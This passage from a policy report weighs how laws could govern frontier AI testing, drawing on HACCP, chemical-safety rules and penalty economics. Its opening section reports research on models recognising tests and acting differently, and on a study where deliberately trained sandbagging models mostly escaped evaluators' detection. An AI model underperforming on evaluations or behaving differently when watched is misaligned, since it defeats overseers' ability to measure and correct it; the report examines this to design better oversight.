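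This shows that models can recognise tests when asked to, but not how often they consider the question unprompted or whether they act differently when they do. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with awareness of testing, and safety-relevant behaviour changed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably behaves as its developer intends. The model had so often remarked that it was being tested that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable. If a law had made release conditional on passing those tests, the regulator would have had no result to apply.

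Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is a particular problem for a legal limit on dangerous abilities because a low score is a pass, whereas developers normally want high scores. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into two teams to study whether evaluators could detect it. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do worse on certain tests than they could. The other team had to find out which models were underperforming.

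The evaluators spent up to 160 person-hours on the first phase and judged one of the five models correctly. They missed one underperforming model and wrongly suspected all three normal ones. In a second phase, with up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they judged two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the underperforming models' full performance, but it sometimes raised the scores of normal models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging.

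The experiment was small, with one team of evaluators, and the researchers had trained the models to underperform, so it is not evidence that models do this on their own. It is closer to the Volkswagen case, in which a company wanted to deceive the inspector. The evaluators did badly at detecting the underperformance. Taylor and colleagues also point out that careless training could produce the same effect by accident. A ban modelled on the one for defeat devices might not cover that case, since nobody would have installed a device. More encouragingly, evaluators who can train a model may recover its real abilities even when they cannot tell whether it was underperforming. A regulator that wanted to rely on a limit would need access to train the model, which goes well beyond sending it questions.

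### Narrow limits that can work

This does not rule out performance-based duties for all AI. Coglianese and Crum accept the ordinary brake test for AI-assisted cars. That test is workable because the brake has one function, engineers know how it fails, and an inspector can measure the stopping distance on a track.

A limit could also work for a single, well-defined response from a chatbot. Suppose a law required a chatbot to say that it is an AI whenever a user asks if they are talking to a person, and allowed at most one failure per thousand times it is asked. The regulator could ask in 3,000 varied ways through ordinary customer accounts, which would make the test harder for the model to distinguish from normal use. It could also check a sample of real conversations. A test of 3,000 questions is manageable, and it can be that small because the limit is fairly generous. The limit can be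 generous because a failure misleads one person instead of killing 50.

Similar limits could support broader duties in a law on frontier models. For example, a law could cap the share of dangerous requests that a model's filters let through, measured on a confidential, regularly updated set. This would catch a developer whose filters barely worked. Passing would be weak evidence that the filters could stop a determined attacker, so the cap should be a minimum requirement and not a certificate of safety. American railway rules also pair a broad duty with a specific limit, requiring passenger carriages to have a design that absorbs the energy of a crash and setting how much of the impact they must absorb in tests.

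### Leaving the judgment to the courts

To prevent a catastrophe, a legislature can, instead of setting a measurable limit, impose a general duty, such as the ban in the first version of New York's RAISE Act on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. A regulator or court judges the company's conduct on the facts of the case, so nobody has to choose a test or a number in advance.

British workplace law, for example, requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". *The Need for a General Duty of Care* (Hopkins, 2015) explains that an employer must take an effective precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. That test is still vague, so courts often look at what good companies in the industry do, and so the standard rises as practice improves, without new legislation.

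A regulator can enforce the duty before an accident by rejecting a procedure that falls short of good practice, even if no specific rule forbids it. A company cannot defend itself by showing that it followed a process for identifying hazards if that process was plainly inadequate. Applied to AI, the duty would leave a developer open to enforcement if it ran a weak test, even if it filed the paperwork correctly.

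A general duty can be badly worded for rare disasters, though. Hopkins finds this problem with the words "likely to cause" in the American workplace duty. Dangerous plants have several layers of protection, so removing one may still leave a disaster unlikely, and the regulator then struggles to prove a breach. A regulator would have the same difficulty with an AI developer that dropped one of several safeguards against biological misuse. "Unreasonable risk" is better wording because even a small chance of enormous harm can be unreasonable.

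Even a well-worded duty may deter too little if the main threat to companies is a lawsuit or fine after an accident. The National Academies observe that firms may believe an accident will never happen, and that bankruptcy and insurance limit what firms would pay. The Academies also consider that relying only on penalties after an accident may be unacceptable where the harm could be catastrophic.

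Courts would also have less established practice to rely on than they do in older industries. Good practice in workplace safety has built up over decades, across many employers and court cases. Frontier AI has a handful of developers, and they do not yet agree on basic matters such as what to compare a model with. A judge who asked what a reasonable developer would have done could get a different answer from each company.

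## Rules that make the developer plan its own testing

A legislature that can neither choose a good test nor measure the result it cares about can still require each developer to plan its own testing, write the plan down and follow it. The best-known model for this kind of management-based duty is HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points), the planning system behind the American rules for meat and poultry plants. Coglianese and Lazer report that regulators around the world now use it for food. Its steps are concrete enough to show what an equivalent duty for AI would contain.

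### HACCP and a frontier testing programme

A plant that sells cooked chicken, for example, first draws a flow chart of everything that happens to the meat after it arrives, and works out what could go wrong at each stage and how likely that is. The plant then looks for critical control points, the stages where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. Cooking is one, because heat kills Salmonella. For each control point, the plant sets a critical limit, such as a minimum temperature of 74°C in the middle of the meat, and decides how and how often to check that the limit is met.

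The plant must also plan how staff will respond when a batch misses the limit. They must find and remove the cause, bring the process back under control, prevent a repeat and keep the affected meat off the market. The plant also needs a way to judge whether the whole plan works, and it must keep detailed records for itself and the inspectors.

Some AI developers already have policies with a similar structure. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four parts that these policies usually include: capability thresholds, a commitment to test for dangerous capabilities, the safety measures the developer will add if it finds such capabilities, and a commitment to pause if it cannot put those measures in place. The table fits these parts into HACCP's steps, with help in making a biological weapon as the hazard.

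| HACCP step | Cooked-chicken plant | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Identify hazards | Salmonella in the raw meat survives processing | A novice uses the model to build a dangerous virus |
| Choose control points | Cooking | The end of training, first use inside the company, public release |
| Set limits | At least 74°C in the middle of the meat | A capability threshold, such as significant help to novices |
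| Monitor | Take the temperature of every batch | Run biology benchmarks during training and an uplift trial before release |
| Correct | Hold back the batch and repair the oven | Add safeguards and test them, or delay the release |
| Verify | Send samples to a laboratory | Have outsiders repeat the tests, and compare the results with what users later do |
| Record | Temperatures, faults and repairs | Prompts, answers, settings and the reasons for the release decision |

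A developer also has to decide when to repeat the steps. The American workplace rules on chemical accidents, which are also management-based, require firms to revise their procedures as processes and knowledge change, certify them every year and have an audit every three years. A frontier developer may release several models in a year, so its plan should name the events that trigger new tests, such as a new training run or giving the model new tools.

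The comparison with HACCP works least well for limits. A thermometer measures the heat that kills the bacteria, and a worker can see that 70°C is below 74°C. A developer whose model scores 60% on a biology benchmark has to judge whether that amounts to significant help, which leaves the company a great deal of discretion. Correction is also much more expensive for AI. A plant can throw away a batch of chicken, but a frontier system can cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce.

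HACCP also controls hazards during production, while much AI testing comes just before release. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that a dangerous property such as deceptiveness is likely to arise during training, and that a company can create risks by using a powerful model internally. A duty that followed HACCP closely would therefore require control points well before public release.

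### When management-based rules fit

Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for management-based regulation where the government finds the outcome hard to measure and firms differ from one another or change quickly. Their reasoning gives this grid:

| | Firms alike and technology stable | Firms differ or technology changes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome cheap to measure** | Prescriptive or performance-based | Performance-based |
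| **Outcome costly to measure** | Prescriptive | Management-based |

In the bottom right cell, a regulator can neither enforce a limit nor find one method that suits every firm. It can still use what firms know about their own operations, which they understand better than the regulator does, especially when firms vary widely. Food and chemicals belong in this cell. Laboratory results can arrive after a plant has had to ship perishable meat, and no laboratory test can establish that a factory handles chemicals safely. The workplace rules on chemical accidents cover more than 25,000 sites. Even in fruit juice, a narrow industry, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) observed that no two processors use the same ingredients, technique and building.

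Even when both conditions are met, success also depends on the government being able to say what good planning involves and to enforce it. If it can't, Coglianese and Lazer warn, firms will probably not carry out costly plans in ways that serve the public.

### Coglianese and Crum's case for AI

Coglianese and Crum argue that AI belongs in the same cell. Regulators have to generalise, which works when a fairly stable group of products causes known problems for reasons regulators understand reasonably well. AI systems differ in their purposes, internal design and training data, and developers keep changing them. The possible harms are just as varied, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have catalogued more than 1,000 AI risks. The outputs a regulator might want to limit are often too numerous, too hard to define or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor.

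Coglianese and Crum propose rules under which a company would document what its system is for and how it could fail, set up procedures to find and reduce the risks, and repeat the process as the system changed. Regulators could inspect the documents and the training information, and outside auditors could review the plans. Requirements would be stricter for more dangerous systems and for those with a bad record. Coglianese and Crum would also allow some narrow fixed rules alongside the plans. For example, a law could require a chatbot to give crisis line details when a user asks how to harm themselves.

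Much of this variety comes from products that a law on frontier models would not cover. The frontier companies are fairly alike, and Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten in the United States. A regulator with 50 specialists could assign at least five to each company, and so know each one better than any agency could know 25,000 chemical sites.

*Regulating Multifunctionality*, by Coglianese and Crum, extends the argument to general-purpose models, which pose many different risks because they have so many uses. This version of the argument applies even if there are only five frontier developers. But for a law aimed only at catastrophes, the variety that matters is in the ways a model could contribute to each harm. A model might help with a biological attack by explaining a method, troubleshooting a failed experiment or operating laboratory software, and each of these needs a different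 test.

Frontier AI is changing quickly, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores illustrate, so fixed methods suit it poorly even if the companies are alike. This is a better reason to choose management-based regulation for it.

Developers also know things about testing their own models that a regulator does not. According to Schuett and colleagues, the best way to draw out a model's abilities can vary significantly between models, and the developer's staff know which techniques work. The ARC-AGI-3 results support the claim that models vary, since an adapted setup raised some models' scores much more than others'. The risk of an AI catastrophe is also at least as hard to measure as the risk of a chemical accident.

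Coglianese and Crum are therefore right about frontier developers, but mostly because of rapid change, private knowledge and poor measurement, and much less because of AI's many uses. This affects how the law should be designed, because a regulator of thousands of varied firms has to trust most of them to judge their own plans. A regulator of ten developers could read every plan and reject a bad one before anybody relied on it. Coglianese and Lazer explain that advance approval becomes too expensive when a regulator has many sites relative to its budget. In their example of fish processing, Canada approves processors' plans in advance, while the poorly funded FDA does not.

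They also expect early involvement to help where the law cannot state clearly what makes a plan acceptable, which is true of AI testing. Approval would take time, but a regulator that approved a developer's testing plan would not have to approve every model tested under it. The regulator would also need staff who can recognise a weak plan, and that requirement is harder to meet.

### How much detail to require

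Coglianese and Lazer compare two management-based laws that differ greatly in how much they specify. Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to make a "good faith and reasonable effort" to identify and evaluate ways of using less. The EPA's rules on chemical accidents list eight matters that a firm's operating instructions must cover, including start-up, emergency shutdown and equipment inspections. The rules also require refresher training at least every three years.

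Vague duties are hard to enforce fairly. If a law only required "appropriate tests", one inspector might accept a trial with 30 novices and another might reject it, and the developer could not know in advance which to expect. An inspector too close to a company could also use the vagueness to favour the company. But a law that specified the number of novices, the prompts and the software would remove developers' freedom to adapt their tests, which is the reason for letting them plan the testing.

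The EPA's list suggests a compromise, because it names the situations that a firm must plan for and lets the firm write the instructions. An AI law could similarly require a developer's plan to state, for each serious risk:

- the scenarios that the developer considered
- the capability threshold, and the evidence that would show a model had crossed it
- how testers will bring out the model's full abilities
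- who can approve a release, and on what grounds
- which events will lead to new tests.

An inspector could easily check that a plan covered all five items. The list would also go out of date slowly, since it does not name a specific test. But a developer could cover every item badly, for example by planning a single afternoon of questions from its own staff. Requiring the developer to give reasons for each choice would help, because a reviewer could then challenge those reasons, but the law would still have to let the reviewer act on a poor answer.

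Another response is to keep the binding rule general and publish detailed guidance that firms do not have to follow. The FDA's HACCP guidance describes what would probably make a plan acceptable. A processor may use other controls that give an equivalent assurance of safety, but it must then show scientifically that they are adequate. An AI regulator could likewise recommend a design for uplift trials, including the sample size and comparison group, and accept a different method if the developer showed it was at least as good at detecting danger.

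Coglianese and Lazer note that firms may come to treat guidance as binding. That risk is probably greater in AI than in food. A food processor can use established microbiology to defend an unusual method, but AI evaluators still disagree about basic questions, so a cautious developer might copy the official example even if it had a better test. Guidance still seems the best place for details about test methods. A regulator can usually replace guidance faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and an outdated example does less damage when developers are free to depart from it.

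### Starting with principles

The right amount of detail may change as testing improves. Schuett and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, recommend that governments start with high-level principles and move towards specific rules later. They use "principle-based" for a broad category that includes management-based and performance-based regulation, whereas *Regulatory Markets* (2023) uses "principles-based" to mean performance-based regulation alone. One of their sample principles, that developers must reduce risks to an acceptable level, is a general duty in this report's terms. They suggest that a developer could comply by adopting a good capability scaling policy. A law that required such a policy would be management-based.

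This would be demanding regulation. Regulators would have powers to investigate, and they might require a safety case before a developer deployed a new system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. Independent evaluators would test the models and check whether companies had followed their own policies. Governments would urgently hire experts.

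Schuett and colleagues would set the level of detail separately for each requirement. They would keep testing duties abstract in statutes, regulations and even voluntary standards, because best practices did not yet exist when they wrote. A law might name the types of capability to test and require developers to involve independent evaluators and use the results in deployment decisions. Reporting duties could be specific from the start, because governments already know roughly what information they need and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. The same reasoning would allow early rules on record-keeping and evaluators' access, which don't depend on settling how to test.

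The proposal depends on seven assumptions:

- Frontier AI's risks are poorly understood and changing quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are in the best position to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
- Regulators are nevertheless better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
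- Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Schuett and colleagues accept that more detailed rules might be preferable if any of these assumptions is wrong. The most important is that regulators can judge a developer's practices, because loose principles protect nobody unless a regulator can correct a bad plan. Regulators could plausibly spot obvious mistakes, since an official who could not design the ideal uplift trial could still notice that a developer had left the safety filters on. It is less certain that they would spot subtle ones. Even specialists misjudged most of the models in the sandbagging experiment by Taylor and colleagues. Judging a testing programme is a different task, but the regulator would still need to know whether the programme would have caught a model that was hiding its abilities.

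Schuett and colleagues admit that the assumption about incentives does not clearly favour either approach. A company that puts profit first may interpret a principle to suit itself, or follow the letter of a detailed rule while defeating its purpose.

Regulation can also move from detailed requirements towards principles. The US regulator of nuclear power plants began moving this way in the 1990s, because its requirements seemed too burdensome and had not prevented major accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island. But nuclear regulators initially knew more than the industry, because the technology came from the military. AI regulators begin by knowing less than the industry, which is a good reason to start with principles.

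When to move from principles to rules is less clear. Schuett and colleagues would wait for better practices and more capable regulators, but they don't set a date. A government that never hired experts could keep loose principles indefinitely. A legislature could reduce this risk by requiring the regulator to report every two years on which parts of testing had become settled enough to write into rules.

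### Covering developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan focus more on whom the law should cover. They would apply frontier regulation to large developers, such as any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, rather than to models above a computing threshold. They argue that the computing power used in training has become a poorer guide to danger because newer models also gain ability by reasoning for longer when they answer. OpenAI's small o1-mini could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations. It is also unclear whether to count the computing that a developer uses to generate training data or restart a failed run.

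The choice affects when a developer has to test. A duty to test every new model before release requires a definition of "new model", which is hard to write when developers constantly adjust existing models, combine them and give them tools. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that each covered developer report, at regular intervals, any major new capabilities it has found and how it tested for them. Between reports, it would have to disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm, whether or not it called the result a new model.

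Someone would still have to define "substantial", but developers and regulators would be arguing about how dangerous a change was rather than whether it had produced a new model. A duty on the whole company could also cover dangers that testing a model would never reveal, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems.

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe requirements their proposal could place on developers, from disclosure, through mandatory plans for managing risk, to licences and constant inspection like those for nuclear plants, but they endorse none of them. They concede that a law covering only the biggest spenders would miss smaller companies' models with dangerous abilities if these became cheap to develop. The two state laws combine both approaches by setting a computing threshold for models and extra duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

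### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

A management-based law can leave developers to set their own capability thresholds. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, calls this a democratic deficit, because companies and industry-led standards bodies decide how much risk the public should bear. Hadfield considers this much less of a problem in food safety, where people understand the risks well. This is an important limit on the comparison with HACCP, because there is little dispute about what counts as unsafe chicken, even if a plant chooses its own cooking temperature, but no similar agreement about how much help with biology makes an AI model unsafe.

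Hadfield also describes a technical deficit. AI developers have no equivalent of the established science that drug companies use to decide which risks to test for and how to run a trial. Governments cannot supply the missing technical standards either, so they leave much of the work to industry.

To address both problems, Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the outcomes and license private regulators to enforce them. For example, the government might require that a model not make a non-state group more likely to develop a biological weapon than it already is with existing non-AI tools. Competing private regulators would turn this into technical requirements and tests, and each developer would choose its regulator. A private regulator would have to keep showing the government that its methods achieved the outcome.

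This would let public officials decide how much risk is acceptable, but they would still lack the science to measure it. Officials supervising the private regulators would need to know whether the regulators' tests could detect the prohibited increase in risk. The same measurement problem makes performance-based rules so hard to apply to frontier models. Private regulators that competed for developers' business would also have a reason to be lenient. Coglianese and Lazer raise this concern about outside auditors, and New Zealand's competing building certifiers are a discouraging precedent.

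Hadfield's more modest proposal is a register of the most advanced models. Developers would tell the government in confidence how they had trained each model, what tests they had run and what they knew about its risks, but they would not have to run any particular test. Businesses would have to check that a model was registered before buying it, so the government could quickly halt its deployment by suspending the registration. Officials would also learn how several developers test their models, which they would need to know before judging any developer's testing plan.

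A legislature could accept Hadfield's democratic argument without creating a market in regulators. It could state in general terms how much added risk is unacceptable, require each developer to turn that into thresholds and tests, and let a public agency reject thresholds that are too high. Developers would still choose their own methods. The agency would have to explain its rejections, and over time those explanations could become guidance for other developers.

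## Whether developers will plan honestly and keep to their plans

A developer that designs its own tests can choose easy ones. If a test reveals a danger, the developer may decide that the safeguards it promised are too expensive. Coglianese and Lazer set out a simple model of when firms behave this way and which duties a government has to enforce to stop them.

### The two-stage model

In the model, a firm makes two decisions. It first decides whether to plan, which means studying its risks and working out how to reduce them. Once it knows what the plan involves, it decides whether to carry it out. Five quantities affect these decisions:

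- **Cp** is the cost of planning, which the firm knows before it starts.
- **M** is what the firm itself gains or loses by carrying out the plan. It leaves out any benefit to the public, and the firm only learns it after planning.
- **E(M)** is the firm's estimate of M before it plans, averaged over the possible results and weighted by their probabilities.
- **P1** is the expected penalty for not planning, or the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.
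- **P2** is the expected penalty for planning and then not following through.

A firm that doesn't plan loses P1. A firm that plans and follows through gets M − Cp, while one that plans but doesn't follow through loses Cp + P2. When the firm decides whether to follow its plan, it has already spent Cp, so it follows through if M is greater than −P2. It will therefore accept a loss from the plan only if P2, the expected penalty for dropping it, is larger. When the firm decides whether to plan in the first place, it does so if E(M) − Cp is greater than −P1.

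With both penalties at zero, there are four possible scenarios:

| Scenario | Does the firm expect planning to pay? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the government must enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, E(M) > Cp | Yes, M > 0 | Nothing | The EU's voluntary scheme for environmental management |
| B | No, E(M) < Cp | Yes, M > 0 | Planning | Massachusetts's law on toxic chemicals |
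| C | Yes, E(M) > Cp | No, M < 0 | Carrying out the plan | A firm looks for savings from cleaner production, then finds that the changes cost more than they save |
| D | No, E(M) < Cp | No, M < 0 | Both | HACCP rules for food |

A firm may need a law to make it save money, as in Scenario B, because looking for savings also costs money. A factory won't spend $50,000 on a study that it expects to produce $30,000 in savings. If the law makes it do the study anyway, it will willingly make any savings it finds.

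Coglianese and Lazer think scenario D is probably the most common. Food companies have some reason to keep their products safe, because customers avoid a brand that makes people ill. But investigators often can't trace contamination to a particular plant, so a careless plant may escape blame.

### When a duty to follow the plan discourages planning

In scenario C, making firms carry out the plans they already write can backfire, as Coglianese and Lazer show with an example.

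Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million, and a 90% chance that it will uncover nothing worth doing. E(M) is then 0.1 × $1 million, or $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose the government can force firms to carry out what they find. The firm sees an additional 10% chance that planning will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will make it spend $2 million on this measure:

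E(M) = (0.1 × $1 million) − (0.1 × $2 million) = −$100,000

The firm would now refuse to plan even if planning were free. The public loses the $2 million measure and any benefit from the improvements the firm would have made voluntarily.

A penalty for not planning can restore the firm's incentive to plan. If planning costs $50,000, P1 has to exceed $150,000. But even if it plans, the firm still has a reason to avoid discovering the $2 million measure or to hide it. Coglianese and Lazer therefore want the regulator to be able to see how a firm planned, evaluate the data for itself and judge whether the plan fits the data. They suggest punishing firms that falsify data, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders measure some of the data independently.

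### The incentive to test badly

Some AI developers make plans without any legal duty to do so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is voluntary, which suggests that the company sees some benefit in having one. Following such a plan costs little while the tests find nothing alarming, but when a test shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer may have to add expensive safeguards or delay the release. This is scenario C. A law that binds developers to their own frameworks creates the problem in the example above.

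A developer can easily protect itself by writing vague thresholds, such as "significant help to novices", which leave room for argument. It can also put little effort into elicitation, so that its tests are less likely to find that the model has crossed a threshold.

Some invented figures show how much a weak test might be worth. Suppose that crossing a threshold would delay a release at a cost of $20 million. The developer can choose between a thorough test and a quick one:

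| | Thorough test | Quick test |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the test | $2 million | $0.1 million |
| Chance of finding that the model crossed the threshold | 30% | 5% |
| Expected cost of delay | $6 million | $1 million |
| Total expected cost | $8 million | $1.1 million |

The quick test saves the developer $6.9 million on average: $1.9 million because the test is cheaper, and $5 million because it is less likely to reveal the danger. Most of the incentive to choose the quick test would therefore remain even if the government paid for all the testing.

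The calculation leaves out the developer's own reasons to want the truth, such as fear of a disaster. A vague threshold also doesn't prove bad faith, because testing methods are still unsettled. But an honest developer and an evasive one might word a threshold the same way, so a regulator can't tell them apart by reading their frameworks.

Managers also respond differently to the same incentives. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash's summary of a research conference at Harvard, describes Robert Kagan's study of paper mills in four countries. Kagan sorted the mills' managers into five types, from "true believers", who looked for improvements beyond what the law required, to "environmental laggards", who resisted even their basic legal duties. The committed managers achieved better results. If attitudes matter more than procedures,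 a law that only requires procedures may change little. This is a bigger worry for AI than for pollution, because one careless developer could be enough to cause a catastrophe, while many careful mills can make up for one laggard's effect on a river's average water quality.

### A fine compared with a $20 million delay

A law can make evasion more expensive by raising the expected penalty. The two penalty caps compared here, $1 million and 3% of annual turnover, resemble those in California's law and the EU AI Act. The other figures are again invented.

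Suppose a developer's framework requires it to delay a release, and the delay would cost $20 million. If fines are capped at $1 million per violation, the developer would save $19 million by breaking its promise once, even if it were certain to pay the maximum. The fines could match the cost of delay only if a court found at least 20 separate violations and imposed the maximum for each.

With a cap of 3% of turnover, the result depends on the size of the company:

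| Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Chance of paying the maximum at which the fine matches the delay |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $15 million | None is high enough |
| $1 billion | $30 million | 67% |
| $10 billion | $300 million | 6.7% |
| $50 billion | $1.5 billion | 1.3% |

The percentage cap is a much stronger deterrent for large developers, but the table overstates its effect because a regulator has to discover and prove the breach, and may then impose less than the maximum. Suppose a developer has a turnover of $10 billion, the chance of discovery is 20%, the chance of proof after discovery is 50%, and the fine is half the maximum. The expected fine is 0.2 × 0.5 × $150 million, or $15 million, which is still less than the cost of the delay. On the same assumptions, a $1 million cap gives an expected fine of $50,000.

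A delay may also cost a larger company more. A developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so a delay that cost it $20 million would be minor. If a delay costs 1% of annual turnover and the maximum fine is 3%, a company of any size would need to face a one-in-three chance of paying the maximum for the expected fine to equal the cost of the delay.

A developer caught breaking its promise may lose business as well as pay a fine. Suppose it would lose $200 million in business. Even with the fine capped at $1 million, a 10% chance of exposure would then outweigh the $20 million cost of delay. Whistleblowers raise that chance. If legal protection for them raised it from 5% to 15%, the expected cost of breaking the promise would rise from about $10 million to about $30 million. Tripling the fine while the chance stayed at 5% would add only $100,000. On these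 figures, a legislature that had settled on a low cap would gain far more from protecting whistleblowers than from raising the cap a little.

However, reputation deters developers only if outsiders can recognise a breach. Customers would understand a headline about a company that hid a failed test, but probably not one about a company that put too little effort into prompting its model. If a developer's framework is vague, a whistleblower may also be unable to point to a definite promise that the developer broke.

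Lawsuits after a disaster could cost far more than any fine, but a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a weak test creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of $100 billion in harm. The expected harm to the public is $10 million. A company worth $20 billion can lose at most $20 billion, so it faces an expected loss of only $2 million, even if the courts always hold it liable.

*Building Better Compliance*, an article in the Texas Law Review, suggests that more companies may resist the law when breaches are hard to detect and compliance is especially costly. Both conditions hold when a developer can avoid an expensive delay by running a weak test. The article also notes that researchers know little about why companies obey the law, so calculations like these are better for comparing penalties than for predicting what a particular developer will do.

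### What planning laws have achieved elsewhere

The Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires a state-authorised planner to certify each firm's plan, but it does not require the firm to carry it out. Even so, Coglianese and Lazer report that about 80% of the plants in a survey said they had carried out at least some of their planned projects. Scenario B predicts this, because the law is meant to help firms find changes that make economic sense for them. But the plants were describing their own conduct, and "at least some" could mean one small project.

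Massachusetts also credits the law with part of a 41% fall in the use of toxic chemicals by firms in the state between 1990 and 1999. It reports that toxic emissions fell by 87%, more than the national average. Emissions also fell by more than the national average in many other New England states without a comparable law, so something else may explain much of the fall.

Better studies compare plants covered by a law with plants that were not. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used data on just over 31,000 American manufacturing plants to study the planning laws that 14 states adopted for toxic chemicals. Plants under these laws reduced their toxic releases more than other plants did and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash report Bennear's estimate that the covered plants cut their releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable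 plants.

*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) followed nearly 6,500 plants for 16 years and estimated that state pollution prevention programmes reduced the average plant's annual toxic releases by 11% to 15%. These programmes included technical advice, grants, awards, reporting fees and penalties for failing to report, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of planning. The paper also found that the fees and penalties affected releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. This is discouraging for AI because the quality of a test is hard to monitor.

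The best evidence on food comes from fruit juice. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change in an unaffected group to remove trends common to both. They estimated that the rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year and that its benefits compared well with its costs.

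But besides planning, the juice rule required processors to reduce the most resistant germs 100,000-fold, according to an industry association's statement in Just Food, a trade publication. This performance-based limit may have prevented many of the illnesses. Juice outbreaks are also rare. *Juice-Associated Outbreaks of Human Illness in the United States, 1995 through 2005* counted 21 in 11 years, so a few unusually large outbreaks before or after the rule could noticeably change the estimate.

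The figures for meat are less reliable because they only compare the periods before and after the HACCP rules. The Department of Agriculture found that Salmonella became 10% to 60% less common, depending on the product. Like the juice rule, the meat programme included a performance standard, here for Salmonella. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the workplace rules on chemical accidents date from 1992 and the EPA's from 1996, and much of that period came before both.

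*Evaluating Environmental Policies* (Bennear and Coglianese, 2004) illustrates how such comparisons can mislead. Sulphur dioxide levels fell faster in American counties under stricter air pollution rules. But when the economist Michael Greenstone accounted for other possible causes, the rules seemed to explain only a small part of the fall, and their effect was generally not statistically significant.

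### Better paperwork without better results

Some studies found that management systems did not reduce harm or rule-breaking. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) reviews research on environmental management systems, the internal plans and procedures that firms use to control their effects on the environment. Car assembly plants with these systems did not pollute less or break the rules less often than plants without them. British sites with such systems kept better records and trained their workers better, but they did not have fewer accidents or face fewer enforcement actions than similar sites.

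The British result is the most worrying for AI law. An inspector who checked the records and the training would have concluded that the systems were working. An AI developer could likewise have a complete framework, a well-organised archive of test results and a trained safety team, and still release models just as dangerous as it would have without them.

Coglianese and Nash consider the evidence as a whole more positive. Several studies found that plants with management systems had lower toxic emissions or complied better with the law. But many firms adopted their systems voluntarily, and those firms may already have cared more about pollution. Others may have adopted them under pressure. The timber company Louisiana-Pacific set up its system after the EPA sued it over air pollution, and the lawsuit may have caused both the new system and the cleaner operations.

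An EPA programme for metal finishers also looked more successful than it was. More than 300 firms joined and reported improvements they had made since 1992. But the programme began in 1998, and many of the improvements came before that, according to a study that Coglianese and Nash describe. A regulator could give an AI law undeserved credit in the same way if it counted safety practices that developers had adopted before the law existed.

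Overall, planning duties have probably produced modest improvements, especially where the changes saved firms money or regulators could measure the results. But many participants in the Harvard conference thought that the largest environmental gains required big investments or new business strategies, and doubted that planning duties alone could bring these about. Holding back a finished model is also costly, so planning duties alone may not persuade developers to do it.

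Evidence about AI laws may never be as good. The National Academies explain that regulators of industries where disasters are rare often can't use accident trends to justify their choice of rule. A single disaster can also make a sound system look like a failure. So an AI regulator will mostly have to judge the plans and tests directly.

### What auditors found in fish and meat plants

Coglianese and Lazer describe two reports in which the US General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, found that food regulators had trouble with this task.

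The FDA visited fish processors about once a year and looked at one product line. During about half of these visits the line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most processors still had plans that did not comply.

The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant, so it should have done better. In 2000 and 2001 it reviewed 47 plants in depth and found significant violations in 44. Forty-two had incomplete hazard analyses. The reviewed plants made up slightly less than 1% of all plants and may not have been typical, but the failure rate was so high that the problem was almost certainly widespread.

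The inspectors in the plants could check whether workers followed a plan, but they lacked the expertise to judge the plan itself. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said that reviewing all their plants' plans could take up to five more years. The department also kept poor records of repeat violations, partly because it had no standard definition of a repeat violation. Such a definition is harder to write when every firm has its own plan, as every AI developer would.

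Firms can exploit regulators' lack of expertise. As Coglianese and Lazer point out, a firm gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to spot, especially if the hazard is expensive to fix. Management-based regulation relies on firms knowing their own risks better than regulators do, but this knowledge also lets firms hide those risks. An AI developer that privately discovered a new way to get dangerous help from its model would be in this position.

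### Ways of checking

A regulator can check a developer's planning and testing in several ways, and each misses something:

| Method | What it can catch | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Vague thresholds and weak test designs, before anyone relies on them | Failure to follow the plan |
| Filing | A missing plan, or promises that the developer later changed | Weak tests, unless an expert reads the plan |
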